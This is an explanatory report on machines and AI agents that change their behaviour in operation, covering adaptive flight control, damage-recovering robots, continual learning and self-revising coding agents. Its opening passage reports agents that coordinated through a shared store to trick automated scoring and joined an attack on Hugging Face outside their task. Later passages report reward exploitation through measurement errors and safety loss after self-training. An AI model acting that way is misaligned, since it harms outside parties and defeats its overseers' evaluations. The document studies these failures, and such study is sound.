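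OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. While looking for ways to cheat, agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Three hours after the first message on what became the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack grew out of the agents' joint effort to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could trick it.

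These agents soon developed a structure that no person or program had given them. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget for continuing to work. The newcomer became an important coordinator and, while active, sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Other agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. But it did not control the whole group. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and this coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing it after the agents it had assigned found nothing useful.

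The agents also developed shared conventions, some of which spread by imitation. One agent set up a mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created its own because the main list had become too long. More agents adopted the idea over the following day, at least one of them after looking at another agent's mailbox.

Other conventions for shared resources let an agent be the "owner" of a file, ask others to "hold" their changes, or "veto" a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded a replacement. When the owner returned, it accepted the replacement. Inviting vetoes worked less well when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan. In another case, an agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite a request to hold.

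Faulty information was a problem too. Agents that set up automatic alerts sometimes triggered them by accident and had to post corrections. One agent predicted a wave of system resets from very little evidence, but the prediction failed and others quickly rejected it. Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and the board received 429 signed messages. However, a signature helps only if the reader checks it, and the investigators found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

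The attack spread as a cascade. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a working way into Hugging Face's systems. Participation then rose quickly, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active in that period joined. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, sometimes under pressure from others. These experiments gave the group information about the scoring that a single agent would have struggled to get.

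The investigators could not read all the records themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have overstated how impressive the coordination was. The case also doesn't show how readily other agents would organise themselves, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases.

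Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended them. Activity then fell sharply, whereas the simulated robots regrouped after losing up to two-thirds of their number. The loss of the coordinators may not fully explain the drop, because the attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

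## How learning in operation changes behaviour

Learning changes the rule a machine uses to turn sensor readings into actions. Its behaviour can then differ from what engineers tested, by an amount that depends on what the learning can alter. An adaptive controller alters a few numbers in a fixed design. A robot with a stored repertoire can switch to a very different behaviour, but only to one it has already stored. A system that learns by trial and reward may do something that nobody has programmed or simulated.

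### Tuning a known controller

An adaptive controller adds a correction to an ordinary controller. In a series of NASA flights with a modified F-15 fighter, small neural networks computed the correction for each axis of movement as a weighted sum of inputs, which the software subtracted from the command. It updated each weight *W* 80 times a second:

Δ*W* = −*G*(*eb* + *L*|*e*|*W*)Δ*t*

- *e* is the error, a measure of how far the aircraft's response falls short of the desired one. With no error, the weight stays where it is.
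- *b* is the input that the weight multiplies, such as the pitch command.
- *G* is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of learning.
- *L* sets how strongly the law pulls the weight back towards zero, to contain its growth.
- Δ*t* is the time step, 0.0125 seconds.

Suppose a failure halves the response to a command of 1, so the error is 0.5. If *G*Δ*t* is 0.4 and *L* is zero, the weight moves from 0 to −0.2. Subtracting the correction raises the command to 1.2, the response rises to 0.6, and the error falls to 0.4. Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error. As the weight approaches −1, the command approaches twice its original value, which restores the correct response without the software needing to identify the failure. With *L* at 2, the weight would stop at −0.5 and a quarter of the response would still be missing.

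*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports how this worked in flight tests in early 2006. The software simulated a failure by freezing the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

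Both pilots rated the healthy aircraft 2 for fine tracking. With the surface frozen and no adaptation, one pilot gave a rating of 5, but he later rated the same failure 3 because he had learned to fly with it. He was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally during the task, which left the software less to improve. This may also have affected what the networks learned, because pitch and roll now changed together.

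Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, and in one case it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. But the second pilot experienced pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses get out of step and sustain each other. He rated sideways control at 7 in two of his three tests. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and traced the problem to one weight in the pitch network. A larger weight in the roll network would have offset it, but that weight barely changed because of a dead zone, a range of small errors that do not trigger learning. Engineers had set the dead zones 20 per cent above the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres, to stop the networks from adapting constantly, and the roll errors stayed within that range even while the aircraft was oscillating.

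In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found a further cause. One of the networks' inputs was the ordinary controller's own correction, which the software computed from the same error that drove the learning. The error and the correction usually had the same sign, so their product, *eb*, pushed the weight in one direction only. Delays of four or five time steps made this worse. The growing weight caused oscillations, which produced more error and further growth.

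The redesigned system left out that input and used one dead zone per axis. It also learned more slowly during large commands and let unused weights decay. In a manoeuvre that banked the aircraft from side to side, the largest roll error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation and 7 with it. For fine tracking with the frozen surface, the average rating was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first version and 3 with the redesign. Burken and colleagues caution that a firm conclusion would need more ratings.

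A mathematical proof already showed that the first version's tracking error and weights would stay within bounds. An oscillation can also stay within bounds, so the proof did not ensure that a pilot could fly the aircraft comfortably. In a summary of the tests, Bosworth reports that the safety system switched the experiment off only after very aggressive pilot inputs, and notes that the pilot's adaptation interacted with the software's. Simulations could not easily have predicted that interaction. Adaptive autopilots date from the early 1950s, but research declined after an X-15 rocket plane crashed.

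### Searching a stored repertoire

Retuning a few weights is unlikely to turn a six-legged walk into a good five-legged one. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a large store of gaits and a way to find a good one after damage, a method they call intelligent trial and error. Each gait consists of 36 numbers with 21 possible values apiece, which allows more than 10⁴⁷ gaits.

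Before a six-legged robot goes into service, a program called MAP-Elites sorts gaits into cells by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. Each leg's share is recorded as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so there are 5⁶, or 15,625, cells.

1. The program creates 400 random gaits, simulates each for five seconds and files the gait and the distance covered in the matching cell.
2. It copies a stored gait at random and changes some of the copy's numbers.
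3. It simulates the copy and keeps it if the matching cell is empty or holds a slower gait.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has run 40 million simulations.

This took about two weeks on one computer and filled about 13,000 cells. For the cell in which no foot ever touches the ground, the program found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and crawls on its elbows. The researchers had expected no solution for that cell, according to their press material for *Robots that can adapt like animals*.

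The map contains predictions for an intact robot, so many are wrong after damage. The software corrects them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that uses each trial to revise the predictions for similar gaits as well:

*μ*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**m** − **p**)

*P*(*x*) is the map's prediction for gait *x*. The list **m** contains the distances measured so far, and **p** contains the map's predictions for the same gaits, so the bracket gives the prediction errors. The list **k** gives the similarity of *x* to each tested gait. The matrix **K** gives the similarity of the tested gaits to one another, which stops two nearly identical trials from counting as separate evidence. After a single trial, the formula adds the error to each gait's prediction, multiplied by that gait's similarity to the tested one.

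In the following invented example, the robot tries gait A and covers 0.5 metres instead of 1.5. Gait B differs from A by 25 percentage points in one leg's contact with the ground, and gait C differs from A by 100 points. The similarities between gaits come from the researchers' formula and settings.

| Gait | Map's prediction | Similarity to A | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 m | 1.00 | 0.50 m |
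| B | 1.45 m | 0.75 | 0.70 m |
| C | 1.35 m | 0.06 | 1.29 m |

One failure has almost ruled out B as well. The software tries C next because it has the highest value of *μ* + *κσ*, where *σ* is the remaining uncertainty about a gait and *κ* is 0.05, which gives a small bonus for exploring.

The search stops when the best measured distance is at least 90 per cent of the highest prediction left in the map. If C covers 1.2 metres and the highest prediction is then 1.25, the threshold is about 1.13 metres and the robot keeps C. Before the first trial the threshold was 1.35 metres, so the robot accepts a shorter distance as evidence of damage accumulates. The search also stops after 20 trials, a limit it reached in only 2 of 240 experiments.

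Cully and colleagues tested the robot with a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, a missing leg and two missing legs. The damage slowed the standard gait from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04. The new gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, after a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. Recovery usually took less than two minutes, but the slowest 5 per cent of runs took 134 seconds or more. When the researchers removed the map and searched the 36 numbers directly with a similar statistical method, they found no working gait.

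The robot only needs to measure how far it walks, not identify what is broken, so the same search can deal with other changes. For example, after staff waxed the laboratory floor, the usual gait failed and the robot found another within minutes. Engineers can also inspect the whole repertoire of gaits in advance, which helps with assurance, although the simulations cover only an intact robot. If the repertoire contains no gait that suits the damage, the search cannot create one.

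### Recovery with and without a diagnosis

T-Resilience, an earlier method from the same laboratory, needs no stored repertoire. It uses a simulation of the intact robot and does not update that simulation after damage (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013, *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*). A search program improves 100 gaits over 1,000 rounds in the simulation. Every 40 rounds, the robot tries one of them for three seconds, 25 trials in all. The software compares the distance the robot travels with the simulated distance and learns to predict, from the pattern of footfalls, which gaits will behave as simulated. It then looks for gaits that are both fast and likely to behave as simulated. If the middle leg is missing, gaits that depend on that leg perform worse than simulated, and the search moves away from them.

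Koos and colleagues compared this with recovery through an explicit self-model, using their own version of the method from the 2006 four-legged robot. The table also includes intelligent trial and error, which other researchers tested on a similar robot with somewhat different damage.

| Method | Preparation | Recovery time | Result after damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent trial and error | Two weeks of simulation | About 1 minute | 3 to 7 times as fast as the standard gait |
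| T-Resilience | A simulation of the intact robot | About 20 minutes | 1.8 to 4.5 times as fast, where the standard gait still worked |
| Explicit self-model | A simulation of the intact robot | About 250 minutes | No working gait |

The self-model's poor result needs some caution because the researchers ran each test only five times, on a more complicated robot than the original and with noisier measurements. The self-model sometimes had the wrong body shape, and gaits that worked in it failed on the real robot. Most of the self-model's 250 minutes was computing time, which faster computers reduce. The robot moved for only 3.6 minutes with the self-model, compared with 6.3 with T-Resilience.

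Intelligent trial and error suits a machine that must recover quickly and whose makers can do the preparation it requires. T-Resilience avoids that preparation but works poorly when damage changes the whole body. After the robot lost a hind leg, it tipped over in about half of the 25 trials, and the software learned nothing from those. The result was not clearly better than that of a simple local search. Koos and colleagues suggest updating the self-model in such cases.

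A self-model is also the better choice when the machine needs predictions for more than one task, or an estimate of force, as the soft wrist did. The wrist also adapted after Avtges and colleagues repaired its cut actuators with glue, which changed the material much as damage does.

### Learning by trial and reward

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each attempt, and changes its policy, the rule that selects its actions, to increase its reward. The policy is often a neural network, so learning can change the software's behaviour in ways that choosing from a list of gaits or adjusting the weights in a known controller could not.

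The software must sometimes choose an action that looks worse in order to find a better one. Suppose the bridge drone gets 10 usable photographs a minute on its usual route. It has tried another route only once, in gusty weather, and got 8 a minute. If it always takes the route with the higher estimate, it will never discover that the other one averages 14. Trying apparently worse actions to learn more about them is called exploration.

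Exploration in a simulation takes only computing time, but a real machine cannot run faster than real time, and its mistakes cause wear and damage. Koos and colleagues list earlier experiments in which legged robots and one snake-like robot took between 20 minutes and 25 hours to learn to move, often with more than 1,000 trials. If each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the robot, the chance of at least one breakage in 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Engineers can block the most dangerous actions, a technique called shielding, but the software cannot learn from actions it never takes.

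A policy can also earn more reward through measurement errors, without performing the task any better. Koos and colleagues' robot used a camera to measure how far it had walked, and the local search found gaits that made the camera software greatly overestimate the distance. T-Resilience largely avoided these gaits because their measured distances did not match the simulated ones.

Recent systems reduce the amount of exploration on the real machine. In a 2025 study, Jianlan Luo and colleagues had robot arms practise delicate assembly tasks while a person stepped in to correct them. The arms reached near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a robot policy that improves through its own attempts and human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled the number completed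 per hour. The company retrained the policy on collected attempts between periods of use, which gives engineers a fixed version to test before the robot uses it.

LocoFormer, a walking policy that Min Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, explores in simulation during training, on many different randomly generated robots. Its parameters then stay fixed, but its input includes a long record of recent movements. When a motor fails or the robot falls, the record changes and so does the gait, even on robots it was not trained on. A policy with fixed parameters can thus behave quite differently from one hour to the next, as a language-model agent can when its notes change.

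### Noticing that the context has changed

A system needs some sign that its old behaviour no longer fits. Engineers call such a change in the data, or in what the right response to the data is, drift. A common detector adds up small excess errors over time:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *μ* − *δ*)

Here *e*ₜ is the size of the latest error, *μ* is the usual error and *δ* is an allowance for noise. The software raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit *h*.

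Suppose the sensor network's predictions of packet loss are usually wrong by 1 percentage point, with *δ* at 0.5 and *h* at 5. A single cycle with an error of 4 points raises *S* to 2.5, and five ordinary cycles bring it back to zero. But if new metal shelves raise the usual error to 2.5 points, *S* grows by about 1 per cycle and passes the limit *h* after five or six cycles, even if no single error is alarming. Choosing *h* involves the same trade-off between speed and false alarms as the drone's rotor alarm.

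This detector needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. When the answer arrives late or never, engineers can instead use a detector that compares new inputs with earlier ones. This second detector may react to harmless changes, such as camera images darkening at dusk, and it misses cases where familiar inputs require a new response.

The F-15's dead zones had a related role. They set how large an error had to be for the system to learn from it, and they failed because they were too wide. Intelligent trial and error starts when performance drops by an amount the user sets. Cully and colleagues left to future research how to choose that amount automatically and what happens if the process starts too early.

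### What learning can erase

When a neural network learns to handle new conditions, it may lose its ability to handle the old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same parameters serve many purposes, and training on new data changes them regardless of the effect on earlier skills.

Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias measured how much a network forgets as it learns in a 2019 experiment that trained it on images of handwritten digits, two digits at a time. After the last pair, it classified only about 20 per cent of images across all ten digits correctly, because it still recognised the last two digits but not the other eight. The same kind of network reached 98 per cent when it learned all the digits together.

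One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Training then minimises

*L*(*θ*) + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)²

where *L* is the error on the new task, *θ*ᵢ\* is the old value of parameter *i*, *F*ᵢ estimates its importance and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. In the digit test, this left the accuracy at about 20 per cent. It worked much better in an easier version, in which the network was told which pair it was looking at. Mixing in imitations of the earlier digits, which a second network generated, raised the accuracy in the harder version to about 91 per cent. This approach is called replay, and it can also use stored examples. Engineers can instead freeze the main network and train a small add-on for each task, provided the system can tell which add-on it needs.

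The way a model learns also affects how much it forgets. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained to copy examples, even when both did equally well on the new task. They found that models forgot more when training had moved their outputs on the new task further from their original ones.

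A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early in the series to 77 per cent by the 2,000th task, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Many of its internal units had stopped contributing. A short test would miss this decline, because the system learns well at first.

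Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the least useful units to new random values, which kept the network able to learn. The remedies for the two problems can work against each other. Strongly protecting old parameters leaves less room for new learning, and resetting a unit that looks useless in summer may erase what a drone needs to fly in winter.

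## How agents revise their own memory, tools and code

Language-model agents can also learn in operation, through self-revision. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent by the four parts that can change:

*θ* = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

The workflow is the order in which the control code calls the model and the tools. Here *θ* stands for the whole agent, not just the model's parameters. After a task, an update function *f* uses the record *τ* of what the agent did and the feedback *r* to produce the next version:

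*θ*′ = *f*(*θ*, *τ*, *r*)

The feedback may be an automatic test result or the agent's own assessment of its work. Developers usually choose *f* to raise performance over many tasks, and an update that serves only this aim may make the agent less safe.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a change to the scaffold as self-evolution only if the agent's own experience led to it and later runs load it. A reusable procedure that the agent extracts from a log qualifies, even if a person has to approve it first, but the growth of the log itself under a fixed rule does not.

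### Four places to store a lesson

The agent that repairs web services stored its lesson about restarting the database as a note in its memory. It could instead have written a tool that restarts the database and checks the connection, changed its workflow so that the restart always comes first, or trained its model on records of successful repairs. Existing systems use all four methods.

SE-Agent, a programming agent, condenses the records of past attempts into strategies and adds them to the model's input for new tasks. These strategies help only if the model follows them.

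DSH Everything, a plugin for OpenAI's programming agent Codex, lets the agent write tools during a task and keep them. Wei and colleagues describe a simulated office test in which spreadsheets from different regions needed similar calculations. Codex wrote tools for looking up and summarising data in batches. On the first task, tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the work took 55 per cent longer and used 16 per cent more tokens (fragments of text), presumably because Codex was also writing the tools. From the second task on, the savings outweighed the extra time and tokens, and after five tasks they came to about 110,000 tokens and 23 seconds. These figures are rough, because two reports of the first task's time and token use differ.

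AFlow changes the workflow by representing each version as a program, running many variants, and using the results to decide which to develop further. Absolute Zero changes the model itself. The same model invents programming tasks it can learn from and then solves them, so it produces its own training data.

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that changes to a model are slower but can help with many kinds of task, while changes to a scaffold are faster and easier to undo. Engineers can also read a new prompt or compare two versions of a program line by line, but they can't check billions of parameters this way.

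### Changing only after a proof

Programs that revise themselves are older than language models. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat developed in the early 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues point out that it relied on its user to judge the results and remove unproductive rules. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that would need no such help because it would change itself only after proving the change beneficial.

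The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility *u*. A typical utility is the expected total reward from the present time *t* to the end of the machine's life at time *T*:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Computation, including the search for proofs, reduces this total. The searcher generates possible rewrites and proofs until it proves that making a certain rewrite now gives a higher *u* than leaving the program alone. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

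If the machine keeps its current program, it continues searching and might find a better rewrite later. The old program's *u* therefore already includes the value of waiting, and the proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each change globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial search method.

The guarantee requires the machine to ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove, and Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. In practice, nobody can prove that even a simple change to a language-model agent will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that works well in one setup but confuses the agent in others. Nobody has axioms that would settle such a question in advance, so Zhang and colleagues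 replaced the proof with an experiment in which the agent makes the change and is then tested on a set of programming tasks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system keeps many versions of an agent and works as follows.

1. **Archive.** The archive begins with one agent, built on a frozen language model. It has a tool for running commands and a tool that can view or overwrite only whole files.
2. **Choice of parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
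3. **Self-edit.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. In the main experiment, an agent that solved over 40 per cent of these and ranked among the best two then attempted another 140.
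5. **Retention.** The system keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The weight of each agent in the choice of parent is

*w* = 1/(1 + exp(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is its number of working offspring. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. In an invented archive of three agents, the chances would be as follows.

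| Agent | Tasks solved | Working offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 41% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 49% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 10% |

Although A solves more tasks, the system is most likely to choose B as a parent because it has not yet built on B. It could even choose C, because a weak agent may contain an idea that becomes useful only after further changes. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

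After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in Python software, up from 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. In a separate experiment, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing single passages instead of whole files. They had also learned to retry when an attempt left the program's source code unchanged, and to produce several solutions and have a model choose among them.

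Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot figures here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search, on which the starting agent scored 14.0 per cent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
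| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 30 points with the full system and by 19 when the starting agent made every edit. Much of the gain therefore doesn't depend on agents becoming better at editing themselves. Removing the archive reduced the gain more, because a single bad edit then became the starting point for everything that followed. However, the comparison doesn't hold spending equal, because a full run on SWE-bench Verified took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly twice as much as a run of either reduced version.

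OpenHands, a hand-designed agent, solved 51.0 per cent of the same 200 tasks with the same language model. From a much simpler starting point, the automatic search roughly matched good human engineering.

### Letting the best agent make the next edit

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a simpler rule for choosing a parent. Their system keeps an archive too, but the best agent so far always makes the next edit. "Best" includes cost and speed:

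*U* = 0.5*p* + 0.25(1 − *c*/10) + 0.25(1 − *t*/300)

Here *p* is the score between 0 and 1, *c* is the cost per task in dollars, up to 10, and *t* is the time in seconds, up to 300. If the agent runs out of time on a task, the system halves *U*. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of its tasks at $2 and 120 seconds each, and another solves 56 per cent at $4 and 180 seconds. Their utilities are 0.60 and 0.53, so the first agent makes the next edit even though it is less accurate.

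Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 to 51 per cent. The rate was 47 per cent in round 9, fell to 27 in round 13 and peaked at 53 in round 14. The agent wrote better tools for editing files and, in round 9, a tool for finding where a program defines a name.

### Changing an agent that people are using

Both of these systems improve experimental agents on a benchmark. In *MOSS*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied code revision to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat services. They argue that notes and prompts can't repair every fault. If the control code sends a message to the wrong place, for example, no instruction to the model will fix that. A correction in the code also works regardless of how well the model follows instructions.

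MOSS collects parts of conversations that went badly, which it finds by scanning recent sessions or through user complaints. A separate programming agent then goes through seven stages: locating the fault, planning a repair, reviewing the plan, writing the code, reviewing the code, evaluating trial runs, and giving a verdict. The trials run in isolated copies of the assistant that have no access to the user's data.

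If the verdict is favourable, MOSS tells the user and installs the new version only if they consent. It then checks every five seconds, for up to 90 seconds, that the assistant is running and responding. If three checks in a row succeed, MOSS keeps the new version; otherwise it restores the last one that worked. These checks would detect a crash, but not bad answers from a version that runs smoothly. The user's conversations and settings are stored separately, so changing versions does not erase them.

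In the published test, one round of revision raised the average score on four office tasks from 0.25 to 0.61.

| Task | Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check support requests against deadlines | Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Check support requests against deadlines | English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Trace faults in restocking | Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Trace faults in restocking | English | 0.21 | 0.90 |

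These are really two tasks in two languages, and only one of the four averages reached the passing score of 0.75. Cai and colleagues tested the repair on the same tasks that had supplied the failures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that MOSS can repair a fault it has been shown, but it doesn't measure MOSS's effect on other work. It also didn't test whether users would review a change sensibly, because the researchers automated consent.

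### Editing the editing procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns a failure into a proposal for the next edit. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable as well. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

The change was made because doing a task and revising oneself often take different skills. An agent that gets better at programming probably also gets better at changing its own code, but one that gets better at judging research papers does not.

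Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and on writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward functions had to teach the robot to walk forward, but for the final test the agents had to write one that made it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
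|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The starting score of zero for paper decisions is misleading because the agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and some of the improvement came from learning that format. The differences between the hyperagents and the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine were small enough to be due to chance, but the hyperagents needed no manual adaptation.

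The meta agents added a record of scores across versions and a memory of what had worked. According to one entry, a recent version accepted 94 per cent of papers because an earlier correction had gone too far. The next edit made the acceptance criteria stricter.

To test whether such additions help on other tasks, the researchers moved evolved hyperagents to grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept each meta agent fixed and let it produce 50 new versions of the task agent. The best grader reached a median score of 0.630, compared with 0 when the original meta agent did the editing. Moving only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so the benefit came almost entirely from a better editing procedure.

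This is stronger evidence of an improved ability to improve than a rising benchmark score would be. However, the advantage shrank when the meta agents could keep editing themselves. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that may be due to chance. Experience clearly gave them a head start, but it may not have improved the final result. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments, and Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) have since used a similar pair of agents to design optimisation software, which they report outperformed recent human designs.

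### How much the scores prove

Small sets of tasks make scores noisy, and choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates progress. If 15 versions of an agent were equally good and each had a 45 per cent chance of solving any given task, the best score on 50 tasks would average about 57 per cent. The effect is smaller when some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, as in real benchmarks. In the experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 17 to 53 per cent, but it could explain the difference between 47 per cent in round 9 and 53 per cent in round 14. A firmer result would need tasks that played no part in choosing the agent.

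In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. The faulty tests don't by themselves make a new agent score higher than the old one, since both are scored with the same tests. The training overlap is more of a problem, because a better scaffold may help a model reproduce a solution from its training data.

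The language model also contributes to every score. Zhang and colleagues put other models into the scaffolds that the Darwin Gödel Machine had found.

| Benchmark | Model used in the search | Model used in the test | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
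| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |

The SWE-bench Verified figures support the paper's conclusion that the improvements carry over to other models. On Polyglot, however, the other models gained hardly anything from a scaffold that had more than doubled o3-mini's score.

Revising an agent's scaffold, the procedures and code around its model, can improve accuracy more than switching to a larger model. In a spreadsheet test that Wei and colleagues report, it raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, from 30 to 78 per cent and that of the larger GPT-5.5 from 37 to 86 per cent. The revision added about 48 points for each model, but with revised scaffolds the larger model scored only 8 points higher than the small one. Robeyns and colleagues' method achieved little on difficult mathematics and science questions.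 The agent mostly passed these to o3-mini, which could already answer most of them, and extra reasoning steps in the scaffold may have disrupted the model's own reasoning. A scaffold seems to help most when failures come from poor tools or lost information.

Gains also carry over unevenly to new tasks. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly matching the agent developed on Polyglot. But the agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

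An agent that revises itself also differs from an AI that helps a laboratory build its next model, because the latter's own parameters and scaffold may stay the same. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. The figure is for August and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures Claude's share of the research work, not how much Claude has changed itself.

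## How self-revision can erode safety, and how changes are checked

After revising itself, an agent can solve more tasks and also be more willing to write malicious code. A benchmark of programming tasks would show only the improvement. Shao and colleagues call self-revision that goes wrong in ways nobody intended "misevolution". It can arise from an agent's ordinary work, without an attacker or harmful examples. The researchers looked for it in the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, usually by running the same safety test before and after self-revision.

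### Safety before and after self-revision

To test how self-training affects a model's safety, the researchers compared original models with versions that had trained themselves using Absolute Zero, on programming tasks of their own invention. All the self-trained versions were less safe. In a separate 200-step training run, the researchers tested safety every ten steps and found that it declined gradually, although the invented tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on its recent failures, no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. These comparisons don't show that training on self-invented tasks caused the loss of safety. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, point out that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety.

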